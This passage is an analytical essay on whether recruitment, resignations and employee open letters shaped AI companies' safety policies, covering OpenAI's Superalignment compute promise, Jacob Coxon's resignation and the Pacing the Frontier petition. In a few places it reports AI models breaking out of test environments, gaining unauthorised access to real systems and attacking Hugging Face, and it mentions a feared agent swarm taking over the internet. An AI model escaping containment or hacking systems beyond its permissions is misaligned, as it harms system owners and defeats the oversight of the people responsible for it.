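Anthropic also kept attracting prominent researchers after February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, joined in June, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. They evidently did not consider a strict promise to pause essential. They may still have considered Anthropic more careful than its rivals, or they may have moved for the research, the equity or the chance to work together.

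Asking safety researchers why they moved and which offers they turned down would provide better evidence. Comparing a company's hiring before and after it weakened its framework would also help, provided that pay and growth stayed about the same, which is rare in this industry.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made a safety commitment that was much more clearly aimed at recruits. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would try to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead it. The company said that, over those four years, it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem. In the announcement's opening paragraph, OpenAI immediately followed this promise with an appeal for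 excellent researchers and engineers to join.

Researchers had good reason to care about computing power, because experiments on large models need a great deal of it. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that month, Leike again paired the 20% with hiring. He mentioned the figure and then said, "we're staffing up the effort a lot". OpenAI especially wanted people who were good at machine learning but had never worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

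The promise got attention from the audience OpenAI wanted to reach. When Leike appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host Rob Wiblin called the project the best-resourced effort of its kind he knew of. Wiblin described the promise as more than 20% of OpenAI's computational resources, but OpenAI had promised only 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it acquired later. If its total computing power then grew fourfold, the promised amount would be only 5% of the new total.

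In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. One source said the shortage had stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

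Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's problems getting chips began. Five said access got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever had taken part. Another said the problems went back to the team's beginning. According to the sources, Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence inside the company to secure the team's share. This is a weakness in the recruitment mechanism, because researchers have the most bargaining power before they accept a job and may lose much of it once they depend on their employer for chips.

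The sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team therefore very likely received far less than it expected. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the exact terms of its promise. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. OpenAI had also dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted computing power used by other teams. But a candidate reading the announcement would reasonably have expected the new team to get most of the computing power.

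The episode casts doubt on the idea that competition for researchers leads to real safeguards. A company can attract researchers by announcing a commitment, then save money by not delivering on it. Candidates could not see OpenAI's computing budget, and even the people on the team did not know what they were owed. A published framework is easier to check, at least when the company also publishes its test results, but outsiders still cannot see most of what happens inside the company. Amodei told Big Technology Podcast that companies where he had worked before Anthropic had a story about making the world better that was "often used for recruiting", but he came to think it was insincere.

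Broken promises can hurt a company later. Leike took his expertise to a competitor, and his public criticism warned other candidates. By then, however, the company had already benefited from the promise for several months.

### An illustrative calculation

Recruitment gives a company a reason to adopt a framework if:

(researchers kept or won) × (value of each) > cost of the framework

Suppose, for illustration, that a framework helps a company keep or hire five researchers a year, each worth $5 million a year more than their pay. The benefit is $25 million a year. Suppose also that running the framework's tests costs $10 million a year in salaries and computing power.

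If the framework also delays a release, the cost depends on how much the company sells. In July 2025 Amodei put Anthropic's revenue at perhaps $4.5 billion a year, or roughly $1.1 billion a quarter. If a new model would raise sales by a fifth, delaying it by three months costs about $225 million in revenue. This somewhat overstates the loss, because the company saves the expense of serving those customers.

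| | Testing only | Testing and a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of tests | $10 million | $10 million |
| Lost sales | None | $225 million |
| Benefit from five researchers | $25 million | $25 million |
| Net result for the year | Gain of $15 million | Loss of $210 million |
| Researchers needed to break even | 2 | 47 |

Even leaders who don't care about catastrophic risk should adopt a framework that requires only testing if they expect it to help them keep three more researchers. Such frameworks are therefore likely to spread quickly once a competitor has one, and to give more detail about tests than about when to stop development.

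Recruitment gains are nowhere near enough to justify the delay. A single three-month delay would wipe out 15 years of gains from the testing-only framework. Companies that accept such delays must have another reason, such as a law, fear of an accident or leaders who sincerely believe in the danger. Without one, they would probably leave the stop rule out, word it vaguely or weaken it when it starts to matter. METR found that a third of the companies it compared gave no conditions for halting development. This roughly fits the prediction but is weak support for it, since companies would avoid expensive promises under almost any theory.

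The same framework can be cheap to adopt and expensive later. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei described Anthropic's policy as having an "if-then structure", so the company mostly pays for testing until a model passes a test for a dangerous ability. Revenue growth also makes delays more expensive. Anthropic's revenue reached about $100 million a year in 2023, when it adopted the policy. The same three-month delay would have cost only $5 million then, and gaining five researchers would have more than covered it. Recruitment could therefore have justified the promise in 2023 but not two years later.

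The result depends heavily on how much the researchers are worth to the company. Some of the elite researchers Curi described have pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If three people were each worth $100 million a year more than their pay, keeping them would cover the cost of the delay. A few stars who cared strongly about safety could matter more than 40 of the ordinary researchers in the calculation. But a company that already pays its stars close to what they are worth loses little if they leave, so fierce bidding for talent can reduce the financial incentive to please them in other ways.

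The calculation also leaves out reputation, which can last longer than a year. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic chose to hold back a model shortly before ChatGPT came out. He thought the decision had "real commercial consequences" but also set the company's culture. If that culture later helped Anthropic hire hundreds of people, the delay may have been worth the lost business. This is hard to check because we can't observe how Anthropic would have fared with an earlier release.

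### Pay, replacements and the small share of safety staff

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to use money to attract AI researchers. OODA Loop reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple for a new superintelligence unit. That August, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported SignalFire data showing that two engineers had joined Meta over the past year for each one who left. Much of that year came before the summer's offers, so the figure reflects Meta's general appeal more than the effect of the campaign.

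Amodei told Big Technology Podcast that Meta had attracted far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some of his employees would not even talk to Zuckerberg. Anthropic refused to match individual offers because it assigns every recruit to a level and does not negotiate. He said employees stayed because they believed in the mission. If he is right, a company with a convincing mission can pay less than its rivals, which makes safeguards more affordable. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so employees with shares could have turned down Meta's money for financial reasons.

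Companies can also replace safety researchers who leave, although perhaps not with people of equal experience. With its 2023 announcement, OpenAI tried to increase the supply by persuading machine learning experts to change fields. By August 2024, according to Fortune, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in recent months. In 2026, Olson counted about 200 people working there full-time on safety. The two sources may define safety staff differently, but OpenAI could clearly still hire for this work after the Superalignment team collapsed. As more people train in safety research, each researcher becomes easier to replace, so threatening to leave puts less pressure on the company.

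Safety staff are also a small share of the people these companies compete for. The companies seem to employ far more people to recruit and manage staff than to work on safety. SignalFire (2026) found that human resources and recruiting staff made up 9.2% of the workforce at six AI companies, while Olson's count put safety staff at 3.4% at four of them.

For recruitment to have much effect on policy, researchers and engineers outside the safety teams must also care about a company's policies. Some appear to. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) reported that during a dispute over political spending in 2026, OpenAI employees warned their leaders that it could drive talent to Anthropic.

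## Did resignations change company policy?

The recruitment argument depends on the threat that researchers will leave, and some have left since 2020. In most cases, the company did little in the next three months to address their complaint. Researchers who left have had more influence indirectly, by founding a competitor or alarming the public, though it is hard to trace a particular policy change to public alarm.

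### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, the policy director Jack Clark and several researchers left around the same time, and the group founded Anthropic in 2021.

In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied two commonly cited reasons for why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI: objections to its deal with Microsoft and to its growing commercial work. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own. In Hirschman's terms, he had given up on voice and chosen exit. But he was speaking almost four years later as the head of a competitor, so he may have left out some of the quarrel. Ambition to run a company could also explain part of his decision to leave.

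OpenAI published its catastrophic-risk framework almost three years after a group of employees left to found Anthropic, and three months after Anthropic published its own. The departures therefore had no visible effect on OpenAI's policy until Anthropic set an example, and by then ARC Evals was also encouraging companies to adopt frameworks.

### OpenAI's departures in 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the heads of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that the company would build safe AI, but Leike publicly criticised it. He wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for more capable models. His team had also struggled to get chips, although the company had promised the team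 20% of its computing power. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) compares Leike's line about "shiny products" with later resignations.

OpenAI disbanded the team, moved its members to other groups and put John Schulman in charge of alignment research. Schulman left for Anthropic within three months. On 28 May, less than two weeks after Leike resigned, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to review the company's safeguards over 90 days. Altman sat on the committee, so he was helping to review the priorities that Leike had criticised. In September OpenAI made the committee independent of management, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as its chair, and gave it the power to delay a release.

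Of all the resignations before 2026, these most plausibly changed a company's policy. OpenAI announced the committee, which still oversees its framework, while Leike's criticism was in the news. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. It had signed the Seoul commitments a week earlier, and it said in the same announcement that it had begun training its next major model. The resignations probably led OpenAI to form the committee sooner and may have helped make it independent. However, Leike had asked for more resources for safety research, and the committee did not bring back his team.

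By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, according to an estimate Fortune reported from Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left that spring after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. He estimated that about 30 people had been working on the safety of highly capable future AI and that about 16 remained. This is one critic's estimate, made after he had left, and it depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Kokotajlo thought people were giving up individually rather than coordinating their departures, which puts less pressure on leaders than a joint resignation with a list of demands.

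Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it was for AI as capable as people, left in October 2024. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. He left mainly to work independently and publish more freely. OpenAI closed his team and moved its members elsewhere. It did not revise its Preparedness Framework until April 2025, and there is no sign that it did so because of him. His departure was hardly a protest, so it is weak evidence about whether protest resignations change company policy.

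Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. paddo counts his resignation among the public warnings about safety, but it drew only about 1 million views. That same month, Anthropic dropped its promise that it would pause regardless of what competitors did, so any pressure his resignation put on the company to keep its policy strict failed. Anthropic had probably settled most of the revision before he left, because it had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy.

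### Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He worked on making models more capable through pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two companies.

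Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human intelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but they believed that no competitor would be as responsible and that they therefore had to reach superintelligence first. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under this much competitive pressure, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

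Coxon wanted governments to intervene or companies to slow down together, and he suggested that this might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Anthropic could have paused its own work, but it could not have met those demands alone. Coxon thought no company, however careful, could safely build superintelligence by itself.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By 13 September, paddo found, the first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation in 2024. Part of the reason may be that Coxon could point to events readers had already heard about. That summer, both companies' models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

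Several of his colleagues agreed with him in public while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He thought the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff said that companies should slow down.

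paddo describes this as a preference cascade, in which people hide an opinion until enough others reveal that they share it. Once Hubinger had given his estimate under his own name, the next employee risked less by speaking. The estimate itself is a personal judgement. The more important evidence is that someone responsible for the problem said his employer had no plan for solving it, which was an awkward thing to admit just before Anthropic's stock market listing.

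Sceptics have questioned how spontaneous Coxon's resignation was. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had worried about AI long before he joined either company, and that a network of like-minded people helped him publicise his exit. Eighteen minutes before his first post, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him. The planning probably increased his audience, but anyone who wants their resignation to convey a message has reason to plan. If he already held these views when he was hired, his resignation is weaker evidence that he saw something new and alarming inside Anthropic, especially since he had joined only that summer. It still appears to have cost him money, because he left before his first shares vested. Hubinger and Marks, who knew the company's safety work much better than he did, also endorsed much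 of what he wrote.

### The statements that followed

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. He set out three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they could examine how it trained its models, check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

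Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. If the companies follow through, this could strengthen their frameworks considerably, because outside evaluators have no job at the company to lose if they contradict the leaders who decide on releases. But such access would not change the thresholds or determine when development must stop, and OpenAI's record on its promise to the Superalignment team is a reason to wait for the details.

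Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. They agreed much more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

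Amodei had held most of these views for months, so the timing of his statements doesn't show that Coxon prompted them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that he was warning of damage on the scale of civilisation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published before the resignation, he complained that political institutions moved far too slowly for AI. At the end of July, he joined more than 1,000 employees in asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, and the title of his September essay echoes the name of their petition.

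The essay gives two reasons for Amodei's change of mind about pacing: AI had started to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Neither reason depends on Coxon. Executives may prefer not to credit a critic, so Amodei's silence on this point proves little, but the earlier statements are harder to dismiss. The essay also appeared alongside statements from other chief executives, which would have been difficult to arrange from scratch in four days.

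Altman's reply supports the same conclusion. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Coxon had resigned only four days before the reply, so the discussions had almost certainly started before the resignation. They may well have involved pressure from staff who were still at the company. Altman was openly following Amodei's example on the evaluators.

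Coxon may still have affected the timing, or persuaded Amodei to announce a firm commitment when he had planned only to make an argument. His resignation gave both chief executives a large audience that was waiting for an answer. Showing that he had this influence would require evidence such as a draft of the essay from before 8 September that lacks the promise about evaluators. The public evidence supports only the weaker claim that he made it more awkward for the companies to say nothing.

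Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warning in support of a bill to pause AI development, but paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting the bill.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it is voluntary.

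Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to that summer's safety failures. Those failures would have given the government a reason to act even if Coxon had stayed, though his warning presumably made them harder to ignore. The terms fall far short of what he asked for, since they leave companies to police themselves while they press ahead and mention future laws only vaguely. Amodei called the accord just "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility. The accord's use of outside evaluators resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, so if Coxon influenced the accord, he most likely did so by hastening that proposal.

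Altman also said at the end of September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This is weaker evidence of pressure than a costly delay would normally be, because Nolan had reported on 9 September that the timetable was already slipping towards 2027, and OpenAI was meanwhile reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

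There is little sign that Anthropic slowed down afterwards. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. That comparison may include months before the essay, so it doesn't show that Amodei broke a promise. He had committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, and wanted any limit on speed to apply to the whole industry. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) describes Amodei's follow-up essay, which proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. By December, the main demand for a slowdown was addressed to lawmakers, as Coxon had wanted, but Amodei had been asking for government help since July.

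### What leaving gains and what it costs

The founding of Anthropic is the clearest example of people leaving a company and stricter rules following, but it also created another strong competitor. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing in part that less cautious companies would dominate if it stopped alone. Coxon's complaint was about this reasoning. People who leave to build AI more carefully may make their new company safer than the old one, but the added competition may make it harder for either to stop.

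Resignations also change who remains. Leike, Schulman and Coxon all moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Coxon later described OpenAI's staff as less aware of the danger. That fits Hirschman's argument that the people most concerned about an organization's decline tend to leave first, although Anthropic may also have hired people from elsewhere who were already more worried, or its recruits may have become more worried after joining.

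Resignations can reduce internal opposition by more than they reduce headcount, as a rough calculation shows. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's group fell from 30 people to 16. If 12 of the original 30 would have openly opposed a dangerous release, and nine of those 12 left, then the group shrank by 47% but the number willing to object fell by 75%, from 12 to three. If OpenAI then replaced all 14 leavers with recruits who were as likely to object as the original staff, the group would have about nine objectors, still a quarter fewer than before.

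The objectors may not have achieved much by staying. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If leaders ignore warnings, a researcher gives up less influence by leaving. But employees who stay can keep records, refuse to approve a test result or tell a board what happened, and leaders who ignored a warning may be more willing to listen after an accident.

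Coxon's resignation probably reduced internal pressure on Anthropic less than Leike's reduced it on OpenAI. Leike had led a safety team, which OpenAI disbanded when he left. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so Anthropic's safety teams lost nobody, and Hubinger and Marks were still there to confirm what he had written. If they had resigned with him, the protest might have drawn more attention for a week, but Anthropic would have lost two of the people best placed to hold it to its promises.

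## What have open letters by current and former staff achieved?

Employees can also object publicly as a group, without giving up their jobs, by signing an open letter. Staff of the leading AI companies signed three notable letters between 2024 and 2026. In June 2024 a small group asked the companies to let employees criticise them. That September a larger group supported a California safety bill, and in July 2026 more than 1,000 people asked the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development.

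Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first frameworks before any of these letters appeared, so the letters cannot have caused them. The letters could still have made the companies easier to criticise, or helped to turn voluntary promises into law.

### A Right to Warn

Thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Three well-known AI academics, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

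The signers listed risks ranging from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to manipulation and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could lead to human extinction. But most of the letter was about who gets to hear about such risks. The signers argued that companies know far more than the public about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, and have little obligation to share it. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they argued, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped those employees from speaking, and that whistleblower laws mostly protected people who reported illegal activity, while many of the dangers were not yet regulated.

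Current and former staff asked AI companies to commit to four principles. According to TechRepublic and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), OpenAI's position on each by August 2024 was as follows.

| Principle | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| 1. No contracts that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and no retaliation by taking away shares or other benefits a person has already earned | Altman promised on 18 May, before the letter, to change the company's exit contracts. A spokesperson later said OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement terms for departing employees. |
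| 2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues, including with government agencies. It did not mention anonymity or an independent organisation. |
| 3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff can also take concerns to the public if they protect trade secrets | OpenAI called rigorous debate about the technology essential, but did not say that staff could criticise it publicly. |
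| 4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | OpenAI's statements included no such promise. |

OpenAI clearly changed its policy only on exit contracts, and Altman had announced that change more than two weeks before the letter. The signers may have made it harder for him to reverse it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not seem to have responded publicly to the letter's four principles.

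The signers had also offered the companies a compromise. They accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed, before going public. A company worried about leaks could have reduced that risk by setting up the channel described in the second principle. No company appears to have publicly accepted the offer.

Some readers thought the letter lacked detail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had made only one specific complaint in the press coverage: some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Kokotajlo later told the news site CalMatters, in an article carried by The Markup, that the release had taken place in 2022 and reached a few thousand users in India without approval. Platformer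 acknowledged that the signers' contracts may explain why they offered so little detail.

CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a research centre at Northwestern University, objected that the signers had written about legal agreements instead of warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control. The signers did give little detail about these dangers, but their four principles covered any "risk-related" concern, so they would have protected an employee who warned about bias as well as one who warned about extinction. The principles also had little direct connection to the frameworks, because a company could have accepted all four without testing any models.

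The letter had a clearer effect on California's legislature than on the companies. Shortly after it came out, an Assembly committee recommended broader whistleblower protection in SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models, and the legislature expanded that part of the bill. Employees would be able to tell the state's attorney general or labour commissioner about a model capable of critical harm, which addressed the gap in the law that the signers had described. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who led the committee, said she had helped add the protections because industry insiders felt muzzled by their agreements. News reports about OpenAI's contracts had appeared only weeks before the letter, so it was only partly responsible for the change.

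### Support for California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test whether the models could help someone cause mass casualties or carry out highly damaging cyberattacks, and to put safeguards in place. The leading companies had already promised much of this in their frameworks, but the bill would have made it a legal duty. By the end of August 2024 both houses had passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it.

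On 9 September around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta declared their support for California's AI bill. *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reported their warning that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons and make it easier to attack critical infrastructure. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and take reasonable precautions. The signatories included Jan Leike and the head of legal at xAI.

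Their employers disagreed about the bill:

- OpenAI opposed it, saying it would slow innovation.
- Google opposed it and told lawmakers it would help make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.
- Meta opposed it and argued that it would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify.
- Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of a proposed state agency. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, it came out in support once lawmakers had taken its feedback into account.
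- xAI supported it.

An Anthropic employee who signed the statement was therefore agreeing with management, but one at OpenAI, Google or Meta was publicly contradicting the company's lobbying while Governor Newsom was considering the bill. The statement is evidence of dissent at those three companies, but it does not seem to have changed their leaders' position. They still opposed the bill when Newsom decided.

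Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, 20 days after the staff statement. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting.

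The blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the story from the supporters' side, doubted this reasoning because nobody in the debate had been asking for stricter rules on small models. It attributed the veto to wealthy opponents such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a 2021 recall campaign. The blog relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, so its account of Newsom's motives is mostly guesswork. But it also described a poll, worded jointly by people on both sides, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

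That poll showed that the September signers had the public's support. Juliette Powell, who teaches AI ethics at New York University and has studied employee protests, had expressed a common view in June when she told TechRepublic that letters from employees "alone don't amount to much without the support of the public". The signers still lost, so Newsom evidently had more to consider than what employees and voters thought.

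After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, and a year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A press release from the California State Senate presented the bill as a way to codify the companies' voluntary commitments. In an announcement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025), members of the expert group welcomed the law as a move towards the "trust but verify" approach in their report. One of them was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047.

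The 120 employees deserve at most a small share of the credit for that success. Senator Scott Wiener and the organisations that sponsored SB 1047 had done much more to put the subject on the agenda, and Newsom had already said in his veto message that he was willing to regulate. SB 53 also won over at least one prominent critic of SB 1047 whom the employees' statement had not persuaded.

### Pacing the Frontier

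The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures by that evening and 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report on the petition, says that signers had to verify their jobs with a company email address or other proof, such as a photograph of a staff badge. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the petition. Encode, then called Encode Justice, had co-sponsored SB 1047.

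The signers reasoned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need to buy time. But any company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind, and nobody yet had the means to slow everyone down together. The signers therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask anyone to pause or slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that some experts envisioned something like nuclear arms control, in which each side can verify that the others are complying.

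This modest request attracted people with different views on a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that people had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive". The number of signatures therefore shows how many employees wanted to prepare for a slowdown, and probably fewer wanted the slowdown itself.

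Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* defends the letter's vague wording as a compromise needed to get so many senior people to sign. It quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the signers were playing down the danger. He compared the letter's opening line, about AI's potential to create a better future, to engineers advertising better commutes on a bridge that might collapse.

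Mowshowitz also relays a count of signers at three companies on the first evening, which Andrew Trask compared with each company's number of employees on LinkedIn. The Meta figure below comes from a copy of the signatory list saved the same day.

| Company | Signers | Share of staff | Company's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Endorsed the petition |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Endorsed the petition |
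| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | No official statement on the first day |
| Meta | 62 | Not estimated | Mark Zuckerberg published an opposing article |

The shares are approximate because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date. Huxiu estimated that about a quarter of Anthropic's employees signed, but that would mean the company had around 2,100 employees, far fewer than the 5,567 Trask found. Even by the lower figures, OpenAI's signers outnumbered the full-time safety staff in Olson's count by about 150.

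The senior signatories attracted the most attention. They included Dario Amodei, four of Anthropic's other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, a newer AI company. Altman was not among the leading names, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials.

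Because the leaders supported the petition so strongly, it is weak evidence that staff pressured them. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, almost eight weeks before the petition. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an international regulator in mid-July. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed a week before the petition, had just shaken Altman. Employees may have helped to persuade their leaders in private over the preceding months, but a document that the leaders signed or helped to write cannot show this. The petition does show that many people at different levels of rival companies agreed.

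### Zuckerberg's opposition and the question of who gains

Meta is the exception. On the day the petition appeared, Zuckerberg published "The AI Future Is for Everyone" in the Wall Street Journal. According to Huxiu, he wrote that he was puzzled by how many AI developers talked about doom, and that it was dangerous in itself to believe AI could be safe only if very few people controlled it. Meta's own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the petition, commenting that AI was "progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for".

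Zhao and the other Meta signers openly disagreed with their chief executive, Zuckerberg, so their signatures are stronger evidence of staff dissent than Amodei's. There is no sign that they changed Zuckerberg's mind. The signers also didn't really answer his objection, because they left open who would decide when to slow the industry down, and a badly designed system could give a few governments or companies a lot of power.

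Other critics accused the leading companies of self-interest. Huxiu quotes a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who asked whether the companies wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had just reached the top of the rankings, and freely downloadable models were catching up.

A slowdown could help or hurt the leading companies, depending on its design. If regulators made every company apply for permission to train a large model, established companies with lawyers and safety teams would cope best, and newcomers might never catch up. If regulators instead capped how capable any model could be, the leading companies would reach the cap first while their competitors kept closing the gap. The petition did not choose between these designs, so the companies could support it without knowing whether they would gain.

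OpenAI's record on SB 1047 gives the critics some support. In 2024 it opposed the bill, which would soon have imposed specific duties on it. Two years later it endorsed a petition that required nothing of it. A company that wanted to look responsible without taking on any obligations would behave this way, but so would one that sincerely wanted to slow down and feared that its competitors would not.
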